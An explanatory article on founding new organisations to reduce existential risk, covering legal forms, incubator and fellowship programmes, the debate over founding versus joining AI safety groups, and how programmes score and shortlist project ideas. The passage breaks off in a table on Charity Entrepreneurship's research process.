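# Founding new organisations to reduce existential risk: how ventures are selected and what is known about their impact

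## What is an entrepreneurial project for reducing existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term roughly this meaning in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, and philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines it by the threat to humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include a permanent collapse of civilisation and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. The usual candidates for existential risks are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI systems that people cannot control.

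Longtermism is the view that making the far future go well is among the most important moral tasks today, mainly because so many people could live then. Many founders and funders in this field are longtermists, but people can worry about extinction without being longtermists, since it would also kill everyone now alive.

An entrepreneurial project creates an organisation to do work that no existing body has hired anyone to do. The founder has to work out what the job is, persuade someone to pay for it and then find people to do it, whereas a researcher who joins an AI company's safety team takes a job whose purpose, salary and manager already exist. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, a small team that tried out ways of helping founders in 2020 and 2021, defined its subject as creating new organisations and projects that are good for humanity's long-term future. A "venture" is any such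 organisation or project, for profit or not.

Gaps are easiest to see by comparison with older industries. Aviation has certification authorities and incident investigators, and finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance. AI had no comparable institutions until recently, according to *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders from Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The call describes "critical, basic problems that no one owns". Gaps can also be much smaller. Marcus A. Davis recalls that he and Peter Wildeford founded the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities in 2018 because too few organisations were doing the comparative analysis that charitable donors need.

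It isn't always clear which projects count. A commenter on the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's retrospective asked whether SpaceX, fusion startups and psychedelics research qualified. It makes more sense to define the category by purpose than by effects, which could include almost any useful technology company. One can then ask the founder for a theory of change, the stated chain of steps by which the venture's work is supposed to lower risk. Some good ideas also don't need a new organisation. Ben Snodin, who led an incubation team at Rethink Priorities, found that several of the AI ideas his team considered, such as a new research agenda, needed an existing group to take them up more than they needed a founder.

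Ventures in this field do quite different kinds of work:

- Epoch AI is a research nonprofit. It measures trends in AI, such as the computing power that goes into training models, so that governments and researchers can plan on better numbers.
- Andon Labs is a company that sells a safety product: tests of how AI agents behave when they run a small business on their own. It was in the first batch of companies at Seldon Labs (also written Seldon Lab), an accelerator in San Francisco, which reports that companies in that batch signed contracts with the AI developers xAI and Anthropic.
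- SecureDNA is a biosecurity project. It offers free software with which firms that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen.
- BlueDot Impact does field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of the people who work on a problem. It teaches courses on AI safety, and the page for BlueDot's *Incubator Week*, a separate programme for would-be founders, puts the number of people it has trained since 2022 at over 10,000.

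### Legal forms

A founder has to choose a legal form early, because the form settles who can put money in and what they can get back.

A nonprofit has no owners and may not pay out a surplus to anyone. In the United States, a charity with 501(c)(3) status can receive tax-deductible donations. Nonprofits usually rely on grants and donations, which suits most work on existential risk because it has no paying customer. BlueDot advises founders that a nonprofit is often the best fit for AI safety, and that the incentives to have an impact rarely match the incentives to grow a business.

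A company can raise sums that few charities could, because investors hope to sell their shares at a profit, and it can pay staff partly in shares. Its weakness is that customers pay for what protects them, while a lower risk of extinction benefits everybody, including people who paid nothing. Seldon Labs listed some companies drifting away from safety-critical problems among the most likely ways its own programme could fail.

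The public benefit corporation is a partial answer to that worry. It has ordinary shareholders, but its charter names a public benefit, and the directors must weigh that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests. The charter lets a board turn down profit for the sake of the mission but does much less to force it to, because under the law of Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty. Seldon is a public benefit corporation, and its co-founder Esben Kran says it helped companies in its first batch re-incorporate as public benefit corporations so that their registration would state a safety mission.

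A venture can also start without becoming a legal entity. Under fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives the project's donations, employs its staff and takes legal responsibility for it, usually for a fee. Impala's profile *Rethink Priorities* reports that the organisation has received 71 expressions of interest in sponsorship and supported 12 projects since July 2022. It lists Epoch and the AI safety group Apollo Research among the projects that Rethink Priorities sponsored or incubated in 2023. Rethink Priorities also sponsored Condor Camp, which looks for talented people in Brazil who might work on existential risk. The camp grew out of a research project by Renan Araujo, a Rethink Priorities employee. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* says that after a pilot and a year of experiments, a new director replaced him and the camp continued under sponsorship.

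Sponsored organisations give up some independence. In April 2026, the AI policy think tank IAPS relied on Rethink Priorities' operations department for administration and answered to Rethink Priorities' board, as IAPS's *Governance history independence funding* explains.

Founders can combine these forms, sometimes in unusual ways. Seldon Labs, a public benefit corporation, raised money for its second batch through Manifund, a charitable funding platform that acted as its fiscal sponsor. Funders received a claim on future shares in the company, and any returns go to their Manifund balances.

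### Kinds of programme

Several kinds of programme help people found ventures. Their names overlap and organisers use them loosely, so it is safer to classify the programmes by what already exists when the founder arrives (only the founder, an idea, a team or an organisation) and what the programme then supplies.

A fellowship gives a person money, time and usually a mentor, and it may never lead to an organisation. MATS, an educational nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, offered fellows in its autumn 2026 round $5,000 a month, a further $8,000 a month for computing, and housing. The round included a new track for founding and field-building. The fellowship that the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project ran in autumn 2020 was more focused on founding organisations. Ten people joined part-time for ten weeks without having to commit to an idea. They tested ideas with weekly coaching,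 and at the end they could pitch to a panel for up to $100,000 in seed funding, the first outside money a venture receives.

A foundry's staff research what projects ought to exist, write a plan, and only then look for someone to carry it out. Rethink Priorities' existential security team took this approach, which it called "project first", in 2023. It collected about 300 ideas, wrote up the most promising as project memos, searched for founders and planned to support them through the launch. The team also planned to spend some time on the reverse, "founder first", which begins with an unusually able person and looks for a project to suit them. Rethink Priorities (2023) argues that the match between founder and project may matter about as much as the choice of project, because a good idea with the wrong founder can achieve nothing or do harm.

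An incubator helps people start a new organisation, often by supplying ideas, co-founders and initial funding. The standard example is Charity Entrepreneurship, run by the London organisation Ambitious Impact (AIM). Its programme lasts eight weeks, two of them in person. It covers participants' costs, trains them, takes them through a structured process for finding a co-founder and gives them a chance at a seed grant. AIM's own researchers choose most of the ideas, so the incubator also acts as a foundry. For the September 2026 cohort, AIM accepted only applicants who did not have their own idea for a global health charity.

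Incubators for AI safety have put more weight on the founding pair. *AI safety incubation program applications open*, a call for participants from Catalyze Impact in London, describes a two-phase pilot. In November and December, participants worked online on joint projects to find out how well they got on while they developed proposals for research organisations. Each pair then decided whether to commit, the organisers judged whether the pair was a good fit, and those who went forward spent January in London building the organisation. BlueDot's Incubator Week runs a five-day version of this test, with grants of up to $200,000 for successful pitches, and asks most applicants to bring a potential co-founder. The rule follows the first, improvised edition in 2025, when BlueDot saw on day one that none of its seven participants were going to start something together.

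Accelerators come in later, to speed up organisations that already exist. The best-known is Y Combinator, which backs technology startups. In this field, Seldon Labs planned to give the five to ten teams in its second batch upfront funding, advice on which problem to choose and how to sell, and introductions to early customers and later investors.

"Founder residency" is the most confusing of these labels because it has two nearly opposite meanings. Rethink Priorities used "founders in residence" for people it would employ for three to twelve months while they looked for an idea. It hoped to hire one or two in 2023, but Snodin later listed the scheme among the approaches his team had not tried. The Founders Residency at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, is for people who have already decided what to build. For six months, three to six founding teams get desks, a staff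 member who helps with decisions, help with hiring, and introductions to funders. Constellation doesn't pay the teams, take equity or set a curriculum, and it expects most teams to arrive with funding. The residency works much like an accelerator without the investment. Constellation sends people who are still exploring ideas to its Astra Fellowship, where a senior mentor helps them scope a project. A third programme, the Generator Residency, takes individual generalists for three months and has them build projects for the wider field.

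### Programmes and dates

| Programme | Years |
|---|---|
| Charity Entrepreneurship | from 2019 |
| Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project | 2020–21 |
| Rethink Priorities' existential security team | 2022–23 |
| Catalyze Impact | from 2024 |
| Seldon Labs | from 2025 |
| BlueDot's Incubator Week | from 2025 |
| Constellation's Founders Residency | next cohort 2027 |

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project shut down in May 2021. Rethink Priorities' team moved away from incubation at the end of 2023, and its members went on to work under what Rethink Priorities called "a new banner".

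Charity Entrepreneurship still runs, with cohorts for September 2026 and February 2027. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Charity Entrepreneurship Incubation Program (September 2026 / February 2027)* lists their focus as global health, development and animal welfare, so the programme is relevant here mostly as a model. BlueDot's *Programs* still listed Incubator Week in late November 2026, but gave no date for the next round. By then, Constellation had closed applications for a cohort that runs from 11 January to 2 July 2027.

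It is unclear whether either of the other two, Seldon and Catalyze Impact, had a cohort under way at the end of 2026. Seldon scheduled its second batch for January to April 2026, and Catalyze Impact advertised for staff to expand its incubation work after the pilot.

### Counterfactual impact

The counterfactual impact of a venture or programme is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a neighbour drives a child to school. If the school bus is running, the child would have got there anyway, and the lift saves perhaps ten minutes. If the bus drivers are on strike and nobody else has a car, the child would have missed a day of school without the lift.

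In the summer of 2020 Jade Leung, one of the three leaders of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, held strategy sessions for three young organisations. Participants rated the sessions as very useful, but Leung concluded that they had mostly brought forward discussions the teams would have had anyway, and she stopped holding them. Both judgements can be right. Founders can say whether a session was useful, but it is harder for them to know what would have happened without it.

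People often confuse three questions about a venture. The first is whether it survived, which an outsider can usually check by looking for staff, money and recent work. The second is whether it reduced existential risk. This is far harder to check, because a catastrophe that doesn't happen leaves nothing to count, and a venture can last ten years without lowering any risk or close after one report that changed a law. The third is what the programme added, which depends on what the same founders would have done without it.

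An exchange on the funding page of Seldon Labs shows how the answers get mixed. The accelerator reported that teams from its first batch had together raised more than $10 million, which is relevant to whether they survive. A reader, Charbel-Raphael Segerie, asked about the counterfactual impact. Kran replied that Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment in the companies, that one of them, Workshop Labs, credited Seldon with the success of a funding round, and that Seldon had kept out a predatory investor. These claims are about what the programme added, although they come from the person who runs it. They concern money and control, and don't show whether any of the companies has made a catastrophe from AI less likely.

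## Why found a new organisation instead of joining an existing one?

For most people, joining an existing organisation is the sensible default, because newcomers can learn from experienced colleagues and benefit from a reputation that others have built. Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) accepts that starting something new is probably not reasonable under most normal circumstances, but argues for founding because he thought the circumstances in AI safety were far from normal.

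The case for founding has five steps:

1. Nobody is doing some of the important work.
2. Existing organisations will not take it up, or cannot grow fast enough to do it.
3. Capable people are therefore idle, or busy with something less useful.
4. A new organisation could put them to work.
5. It would achieve more than its founders and staff would have achieved elsewhere.

The main advocates of founding new organisations have a stake in the argument. Hobbhahn had just started Apollo Research when he wrote his essay, which he called "certainly biased". Ryan Kidd, who helps lead the training programme MATS, made a similar case in November 2025 in *AI safety undervalues founders*. He declared a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder, and described the essay as hot takes that were less well supported than he would like. Most of the numbers in this debate are estimates by Hobbhahn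 or Kidd.

### Work that nobody does

The careers adviser 80,000 Hours says in *Founding new organisations* that many ideas for new organisations look valuable but few people are able to carry them out, and that donors would often give more if more projects met their standards. Its older page, *The entrepreneur*, argues that gaps might persist because innovation is a public good. People who set up new organisations capture little of the benefit, so too few people do it.

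Some gaps can be found by talking to people in the field. BlueDot Impact staff identified the one described in *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy* by speaking to about 30 people in think tanks, research groups and campaigns, mainly in the United Kingdom.

Lists of gaps are easy to make, though, and an idea can go unused because it is bad. Sources disagree somewhat about how many good ideas remain. *After launch*, a discussion of the charities from Charity Entrepreneurship, includes the argument that so few charities compete on impact that fairly easy wins are still available. 80,000 Hours thinks the most obvious ideas are often taken, and that a founder usually needs some edge over other well-meaning people, such as years of expertise. It is wary of people who decide to be entrepreneurs before they have an idea, because they tend to settle on one that sounds reasonable but isn't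 very good.

### Whether existing organisations can grow

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wants more people to found organisations but thought Kidd's arguments for it were weak. In the comments on Kidd's essay, he said that anyone who only wants a bigger AI safety field should work at Anthropic, DeepMind or FAR Labs, which "can consume tons of talent". He wasn't recommending this, since he thinks growth at many of those places would be quite bad for the world. Kidd replied that a great founder wouldn't expand the field more by joining one of them than by starting a new research organisation or training programme. He may be right about great founders, but he didn't address where other people should work.

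Smaller organisations find growth difficult. One reader of Hobbhahn's essay used to think that expanding them was better than starting new ones, because they already have management and operations in place. Conversations with people at several AI safety organisations changed the reader's mind. A bigger group is harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's bad reputation harms the reputation of the others.

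The claim that existing groups cannot grow fast enough looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2023. *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that many organisations plan to grow rapidly over the next few years, helped by a significant increase in philanthropic funding, but struggle to find chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, recruiting leads and programme managers. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* reports a similar shortage in field-building, where many qualified people prefer direct work.

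These vacancies are at existing organisations, and the people who could fill them could often found a venture instead. They therefore have a better reason to take a job now than Hobbhahn's readers had.

Founding a new organisation makes most sense when existing ones are unwilling or unsuited to do the work, because growing them wouldn't help. An AI company cannot be its own independent auditor, and a research institute that depends on good relations with ministers may not want to run a public campaign.

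### Unused talent

Hobbhahn estimated that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure is for people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of being hired, and the higher figure is for people who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He had no solid method for the estimate, but based it on Apollo's own hiring round, whose applicants he thought could staff a handful of new organisations, and on the people he saw MATS and the large laboratories turn away. He thought independent research was a poor substitute for a job because hardly anyone with a family will take the risk and many people work better in a team.

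Counting rejections overstates the surplus of applicants, since one person may apply to ten places. A commenter on the essay asked why some of these jobs paid so much if there were so many applicants. Another commenter, an experienced machine-learning engineer, described a year and a half of independent research and repeated rejections, but later added that the discussion had led to a good position. At least some talent was wasted because people and jobs were poorly matched, and introducing someone to an employer costs much less than founding an organisation.

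New organisations also absorb people slowly. Charity Entrepreneurship gets thousands of talented applicants, but *Building backwards* points out that nobody can start thousands of charities. Most of the rest would have to work for a venture that someone else leads. If they are mostly junior and the unfilled posts are mostly senior, a group of five beginners will face the same shortage of experienced managers as everyone else.

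### How fast the field would have to grow

Kidd says that applications to mentor at MATS are growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, and applications from would-be researchers even faster, while the number of working researchers grows by a factor of only 1.25. He discusses making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years.

Something that grows by a factor of *g* each year grows by a factor of *g*⁸ over eight years, so the yearly factor needed to reach a target growth factor in that time is the target's eighth root.

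| Growth per year | Growth over eight years |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times (researchers at work, according to Kidd) | about 6 times |
| 1.33 times | 10 times |
| 1.5 times (mentor applications to MATS) | about 26 times |
| 1.78 times | 100 times |

If the field grew by 25% a year, it would reach the lower target of ten times its present size in a little over ten years, only about two years late. Growing a hundredfold would take nearly 21 years.

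Hobbhahn guessed that a handful of existing organisations could manage tenfold growth every four years or so, or a hundredfold in eight, so even growth on that scale might not need new organisations. He asked for more organisations because he wanted tenfold growth every two years. To get that rate, he assumed that making AI safe is about as hard as the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people, or the Apollo programme, which employed 400,000. He thought 100 to 500 people were then working on it full-time, and he expected transformative AI by about 2033 or sooner. He called this part of the essay fairly speculative.

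The arithmetic measures how far growth falls short of a target. It doesn't show whether the target is a good one, or whether a lack of founders limits growth, as Kidd believes. It also counts every extra researcher as equally useful. If a few people do most of the valuable work, or if newcomers drift towards easy but irrelevant problems, ten times as many researchers could produce much less than ten times the benefit. One commenter accused MATS of this drift. Habryka doubts that the world would be further behind on safety if the people doing the most scalable kinds of safety work had never done it. Kidd thinks such work has real value. He worries that AI companies growing two- to threefold a year, which is faster than even his higher target, will leave safety research behind.

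Recruitment can also go wrong. Another commenter, who helped with AI safety recruiting workshops between 2018 and 2020, recalled that the workshops' most obvious effect on any participant was that one left an unrelated job to make OpenAI's models more capable.

### Founders without a market

A nonprofit that makes something useless can carry on for as long as its donors like it, whereas a company would eventually run out of customers. Habryka concludes that founders in AI safety need their own understanding of the problem far more than founders in ordinary business do. He expects that if the field simply encourages young people to start organisations, many of them will end up building training environments (simulated tasks on which AI models practise) and selling them to the big laboratories, which he guesses makes things worse. He would rather founders first showed their judgement by writing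 in public, or learned it from a mentor who has done so.

80,000 Hours says that a leader's judgement about priorities matters much more when there is no signal such as revenue, and that a leader who picks the wrong focus can lose most of the value.

Kidd agrees that founders should think their ideas through carefully, but doesn't think they all need to publish research. He knew of only two startups from the AI safety field that sold training environments, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka answered that selling these environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such startups would appear within a year or two, which a count of past startups can't settle. The two would also disagree about which of the 150 organisations are doing any good.

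Kidd's essay contains some evidence for Habryka's side. It names eight successful founders who work in research-heavy roles, including Beth Barnes of the AI evaluator METR and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Kidd takes this as a sign that the field gives status to researchers but not to builders. The same pattern would also appear if founders who understand the research do better. Telling the two explanations apart would require looking at the founders who failed as well.

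Habryka's test is hard to apply. A reader asked how anyone could recognise good strategic thinking, and Habryka had already admitted that a record of writing isn't a great predictor of a good organisation and that he doesn't know what is. Another commenter suggested a simpler precaution, which is to pair a founder who lacks experience in the field with one who has it.

Experience seems to help in business too. 80,000 Hours cites a 2020 study by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues of 2.7 million American founders whose companies hired at least one person. Their average age at founding was 41.9, rising to 45 for the fastest-growing 0.1% of companies. A 50-year-old founder was 1.8 times as likely as a 30-year-old founder to reach the top tier of growth. 80,000 Hours expects a similar pattern in projects that aim to do good. If so, Hobbhahn's proposal to fund fairly junior groups for a year would often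 back people well before their best years as founders.

### Growth and quality

Some people fear that rapid growth would fill the field with weaker researchers. Kidd replies that programmes and grantmakers can keep their standards high however many people apply, and that most clever people don't work on AI safety yet, so growth might even raise the average. Even if the average fell, he would expect the total impact to grow. A field ten times as large whose members were half as productive would do five times as much, provided the weak work didn't hinder the good work.

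Habryka thinks it does get in the way, because people whom the field turns away learn what the selectors look for and imitate it, which makes every signal of ability less reliable. Some also push to have the standards lowered. He compares this with the pressure on elite universities over admissions and grades.

Kidd and Habryka took MATS as a test case. Kidd said that every round for four years had set a higher bar, while Habryka said that the typical participant had obviously got worse. He claimed that half of them couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of a programme. Kidd rejected that, saying that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the 2025 application. Kidd added that mentors' ratings and scores on a coding test had risen.

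The acceptance rates are weak evidence for Kidd's view. Habryka's theory predicts a surge in applicants who have learned to look good, which would lower the acceptance rate even if applicants were no better. The mentors' ratings are more informative, but Habryka suspected that they rose because MATS had taken on mentors who mainly want engineering skill. Ratings broken down by mentor could test this, but neither Kidd nor Habryka provided any.

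Kidd said that MATS had moved from theory towards experiments, that its participants now spend less time on strategy documents, and that he is glad of the change. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth programmes guessed that quality had gone down slightly, though the fourth also had more very incompetent people. A few participants in the eighth seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it. Both accounts may describe the same change, in which engineering ability went up while interest in the underlying problem went down. A founder probably needs more of that interest than an employee does.

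### Ideas, mentors, money and help

The field may be short of good research agendas rather than organisations. Hobbhahn had heard this objection, and replied that a new group can spend its first year or so repeating and extending other people's work, and will develop its own ideas in time. Kidd lists several research areas that he thinks could absorb more people now. A new group might learn a lot in that first year, but so would the same people in jobs with experienced colleagues, if they could get those jobs.

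Mentors could also be scarce. Hobbhahn argued that many of the best hold comfortable posts at big laboratories, where they have little reason to train newcomers, and that fairly junior people would make decent mentors if given the chance. MATS now has more offers from mentors than it can use. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026. However, a programme that supervises people for a few months may not need the same mentors as an organisation that employs them for years.

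Hobbhahn was openly unsure about funding. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy who focused mainly on grants for technical safety research, replied in the comments on his essay. She wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety, but set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's training or career change. A manager at another funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, guessed that even with twice the donations, the fund would prioritise independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organisations. So the increase in funding that 80,000 Hours reported in 2026 doesn't necessarily make a first grant easy to get.

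Some also argue that good founders manage without help, which is an objection to incubators but not to founding new organisations. In response, Kidd points to the startups that came out of Y Combinator. He also says that without a workshop in the winter of 2021–22, he would probably have struggled to make the connections that helped MATS grow. But Y Combinator picks promising people, so its successes can't show how much its help mattered.

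### What founders and staff give up

Hobbhahn thought the opportunity cost of new organisations was minimal, even if more than half of them failed. Many of the staff would otherwise have done no safety work, and when a venture closed, its staff could take what they had learned to another one.

The case for founding a new organisation is strongest when the people involved could not get another job in the field. Suppose a founder turns down a senior post at an established institute and hires five people, three of whom had found no work in AI safety and two of whom leave useful jobs. The venture adds value only if it achieves more than the founder and those two would have achieved otherwise. 80,000 Hours warns that the effective cost of such staff can be much higher than their salaries, and that more careful estimates of a project's value are usually lower.

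The loss from leaving a job may be smaller than it looks, because the employer can usually hire the next-best candidate, whereas a venture may never exist without its founder. But when employers can't fill senior posts, the next-best candidate may be much weaker, or there may be no other candidate. Someone else might also have founded the same venture a year later.

Results in this kind of work are probably heavy-tailed, meaning that a few cases account for most of the total. Charity Entrepreneurship, which recruits founders, cites estimates that the best charities achieve 10 to 1,000 times as much as the average one. These estimates come from charity in general, where results are easier to measure than they are for existential risk. They are a reason to found or join an exceptional organisation, but much less of a reason to found an ordinary one.

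Temperament also matters. The co-founder of the animal welfare nonprofit Hive writes in *Should you start a nonprofit or join one* that founding is a different job from any role in an established organisation, and that the choice usually depends on whether a founder's way of life would suit the person, rather than on the idea. 80,000 Hours thinks a founder should expect to spend five to ten years establishing an organisation.

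### AI compared with less crowded risks

One of Kidd's commenters favours a stricter test, under which people should found an organisation only to work on a problem that everyone else is neglecting. On this view, AI safety doesn't need a fifth company that tests models for dangerous abilities or a fourth laboratory that studies their inner workings. The commenter thinks incubators and feedback on pitches make matters worse, because they steer founders towards ideas that are already popular, and advisers can't point out gaps they haven't noticed themselves. Kidd answered that only three or four sizeable testing organisations exist, which is very few for so many large and changing models, and that a new one could specialise in biological or cyber risks.

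Kidd is right that a second or third group can be worth having, especially when its job is to check the first. But the commenter's test is useful for someone choosing between founding and joining. If four organisations already do the work, a newcomer can apply to all four, and a fifth has to do something the others would not do with the same people and money.

In a less crowded field, there may be no existing organisation to join. 80,000 Hours opens its case for founders with Moderna, which began in 2010 because few companies were using new RNA research to make vaccines. Ten years later, it developed a COVID-19 vaccine within weeks. Moderna is an imperfect example, since BioNTech and Pfizer had a similar vaccine authorised in the United States a week earlier. Moderna also had a product to sell, and early warning of new pathogens is harder to sell. Future Fund (2022), a grantmaker financed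 by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, used a centre for early detection as its example of a project it wanted to help launch. The fund closed when FTX collapsed later that year, which left such a centre with one fewer possible backer.

Founders outside AI face little competition, but they have other difficulties. 80,000 Hours' *Organisation building* notes that neglected problems have few open positions and few training programmes. Someone who wants to work on feeding people after a nuclear war or a vast volcanic eruption has blocked out the sun may find plenty of work that nobody is doing. But there is no pool of specialists turned down by other organisations, so the founder would probably have to recruit agronomists and engineers from ordinary jobs and teach them about the problem.

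## How are project ideas and founders chosen?

A programme that wants to start a new organisation has to decide whether to look for an idea or a founder first. Rethink Priorities (2023) planned to try both orders and to hire founders in residence. Most other programmes mix these approaches.

### Idea first or founder first

The project-first approach suited the Rethink Priorities team, which was better at research than at starting organisations. There was also some demand for ideas. Mike McCormick had brought together entrepreneurs and executives who wanted to start longtermist projects, and Rethink Priorities believed his group was short of detailed plans. The team gave itself until the end of June 2023 to write five such plans.

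Charity Entrepreneurship argues more generally for starting with the idea, because some interventions are far more cost-effective than others. Even a well-run charity will achieve less if its intervention is weak. The incubator modelled itself on two earlier health charities in India, one sending vaccine reminders by text message and the other persuading mills to add iron and folic acid to flour. Both ideas came from quick reviews of about 45 interventions, which took thousands of hours in total.

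This argument assumes that researchers can tell good interventions from bad ones in advance. They can do that fairly well for vaccine reminders, which they can test in a trial. Judging a new AI policy institute is much harder, because its results depend heavily on who runs it. Specialists told the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project that there was no obvious idea to pursue next, and most felt that the best choice depended on the people available. Some funders also suggested to Snodin that giving founders ideas might work less well than letting them find their own.

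A founder-first programme will accept an idea that looks weaker if the founder suits it unusually well. The risk is that an excellent founder ends up working on something less important.

Founders in residence would have had a salary while they explored project ideas. This removes one of the main reasons people don't try to start an organisation, and gives them time to learn the field and settle on a project that feels like their own. The Rethink Priorities team also hoped that residents would advise on its other experiments, but worried that the posts would attract people who were strong at research and weak at entrepreneurship. Rethink Priorities would also have to pay residents before any project existed, be publicly associated with people who were free to follow their own judgement, and risk a bad hire damaging its culture. Shorter contracts and lower pay would reduce the expense and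 the risks, but would also make the offer less useful to anyone who needed security. Rethink Priorities asked donors on Manifund to fund one such hire as a trial, to help it decide whether to expand or drop the scheme.

AIM's research team finds most of its project ideas in its own research rounds, but it also considers suggestions from trusted collaborators and from people who apply to Charity Entrepreneurship with their own idea. It aims to judge all ideas by the same criteria.

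### Scoring ideas

Rethink Priorities compared its ideas with a weighted factor model. Researchers using this method choose a few criteria, give each one a weight for its importance, and score every idea on every criterion. They multiply each score by its weight and add up the results:

total = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *s* is the score on a criterion and *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

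In 2022, Rethink Priorities assessed ideas on five criteria: existential risk reduction, cost, tractability (how feasible the project is), downside risk, and its own comparative advantage in helping. It then grouped the ideas by their average rank and by how much the scorers disagreed. Disagreement is worth recording because the average can hide it. An idea ranked 2nd by one scorer and 90th by another has the same average as an idea both rank 46th, but the scorers probably know different things about the first idea and ought to discuss it. Another version of the criteria, published by Rethink Priorities, kept impact, cost and downside risk and added neglectedness and "pilotability" (how easily someone can try the project on a small scale).

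An invented example shows how much the weights matter. It leaves out comparative advantage, which describes the team more than the idea. High scores are always good, so a high score for cost means low cost, and a high score for downside risk means low risk.

| | Risk reduction | Tractability | Cost | Downside risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Balanced weights* | *0.40* | *0.25* | *0.15* | *0.20* | |
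| Idea A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5.95 |
| Idea B | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | **6.80** |
| *Weights that favour risk reduction* | *0.70* | *0.15* | *0.05* | *0.10* | |
| Idea A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 3 | **7.45** |
| Idea B | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6.40 |

With the balanced weights, A gets 0.40 × 9 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.20 × 3 = 5.95 and loses to B. With 70% of the weight on risk reduction, A wins. If the other three criteria keep their proportions from the balanced set, A overtakes B once risk reduction carries more than about 53% of the weight. Two researchers could therefore agree on every score and still recommend different projects. A scoring error could also change the recommendation, since A loses with either set of weights if its risk reduction score should be 7 instead of 9.

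Adding scores also lets high ones make up for a weakness that should rule an idea out. Suppose idea C scores 10, 10, 9 and 0, and the 0 means that the project would probably do more harm than good. Its total with the balanced weights is 7.85, well ahead of A and B. A bad score for downside risk can take away only a fifth of the available points, however severe the possible harm. An idea with no chance of working is worthless, but it loses only a quarter of the points.

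Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model* calls this limit on each factor "sandboxing" and counts it as an advantage. In a cost-effectiveness analysis, by contrast, one very large number can outweigh all the others. This is especially likely for existential risk, because so many people might live in the future that multiplying by their number makes almost any project look good.

The simplest way to stop an idea like C is to set a minimum score on each criterion before adding the scores. Rethink Priorities instead examined the leading ideas more closely at a later step, looking for show-stoppers and severe downside risks. That would probably catch C, although by then C might have taken a better idea's place on the shortlist.

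Scorers can also change the weights without meaning to. If they spread their scores for risk reduction from 1 to 10 but give every idea a 4 or 5 for tractability, tractability hardly affects the ranking, whatever its official weight. To correct for this, Charity Entrepreneurship converts scores to z-scores by subtracting the average score for each criterion and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. However, if the ideas really are about equally tractable, this turns trivial differences into large ones.

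Charity Entrepreneurship expected to give the model only a quarter to a half of the weight in a final decision. The rest would go to cost-effectiveness analysis, expert opinion and the researchers' considered judgement.

### How Rethink Priorities narrowed its list

The team published twenty of its ideas in Rethink Priorities' *concrete projects for reducing existential risk* and explained how it had chosen them. About 80% of the roughly 300 original ideas came from people outside the team. Three researchers scored each idea in roughly two minutes, and one or two specialists in each field commented on the best. One researcher then spent half an hour on each of the top 30 while a colleague checked the reasoning. The whole process took about 100 hours.

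The team acknowledged that this was rough. It estimated a 40% chance that it would drop any given idea after another five to ten hours of research, which implies dropping about eight of the twenty. To score impact, researchers imagined a project that went really well, at about the 90th percentile, because they expected most of the benefit to come from extreme successes. The resulting score was "basically just a guess". Rethink Priorities kept the scores private because it feared that readers would take a ranked list from a respected organisation too seriously. One reader asked whether three people thinking for a few days should count as research.

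The list also depended on whom the team knew. About 40% of the original ideas concerned AI, 15% biological risks, 25% building up the community of people who work on these problems, and 20% everything else. Only ideas that someone sent in could be scored, so the process was probably most likely to miss ideas about the risks with the fewest specialists.

A ranking of ideas also leaves out who will do the work. Several of the twenty ideas might be excellent for a few well-placed people but bad for everyone else, so the team would encourage only those few to try them. One example is an investigative group that would expose dangerous practices in biology laboratories.

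Snodin came to doubt that the weighted factor model was the best choice. As he remembered it, the results weren't very different from the team's first impressions, and people had scored projects with little understanding of what each involved. He would rather have found out what the most experienced people in AI safety thought, because he believes their knowledge outweighs the risk of groupthink. Another option was to build up expertise in one area, such as American AI policy, before looking for ideas in it. At least once, his team discovered that an apparent gap was already crowded, after a check it had considered fairly thorough.

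In the end, the team seriously considered 19 ideas, looked for founders for four, and found a founding team for one.

The leaders of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project would have relied less on outside experts. They thought expert advice was helpful, but that incubator staff had to think the ideas through themselves because only the staff know both the ideas and the people applying to work on them. Snodin's suggestion of building expertise in one area first would address that concern. It would also limit an incubator to one or two fields, which the project's leaders also recommended.

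### How Charity Entrepreneurship narrows its list

Charity Entrepreneurship picks fewer ideas and spends much longer on them. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2023-2024* gives these figures for one cause area:

| Stage | Ideas at the end | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting ideas | 150–400 | 50 |
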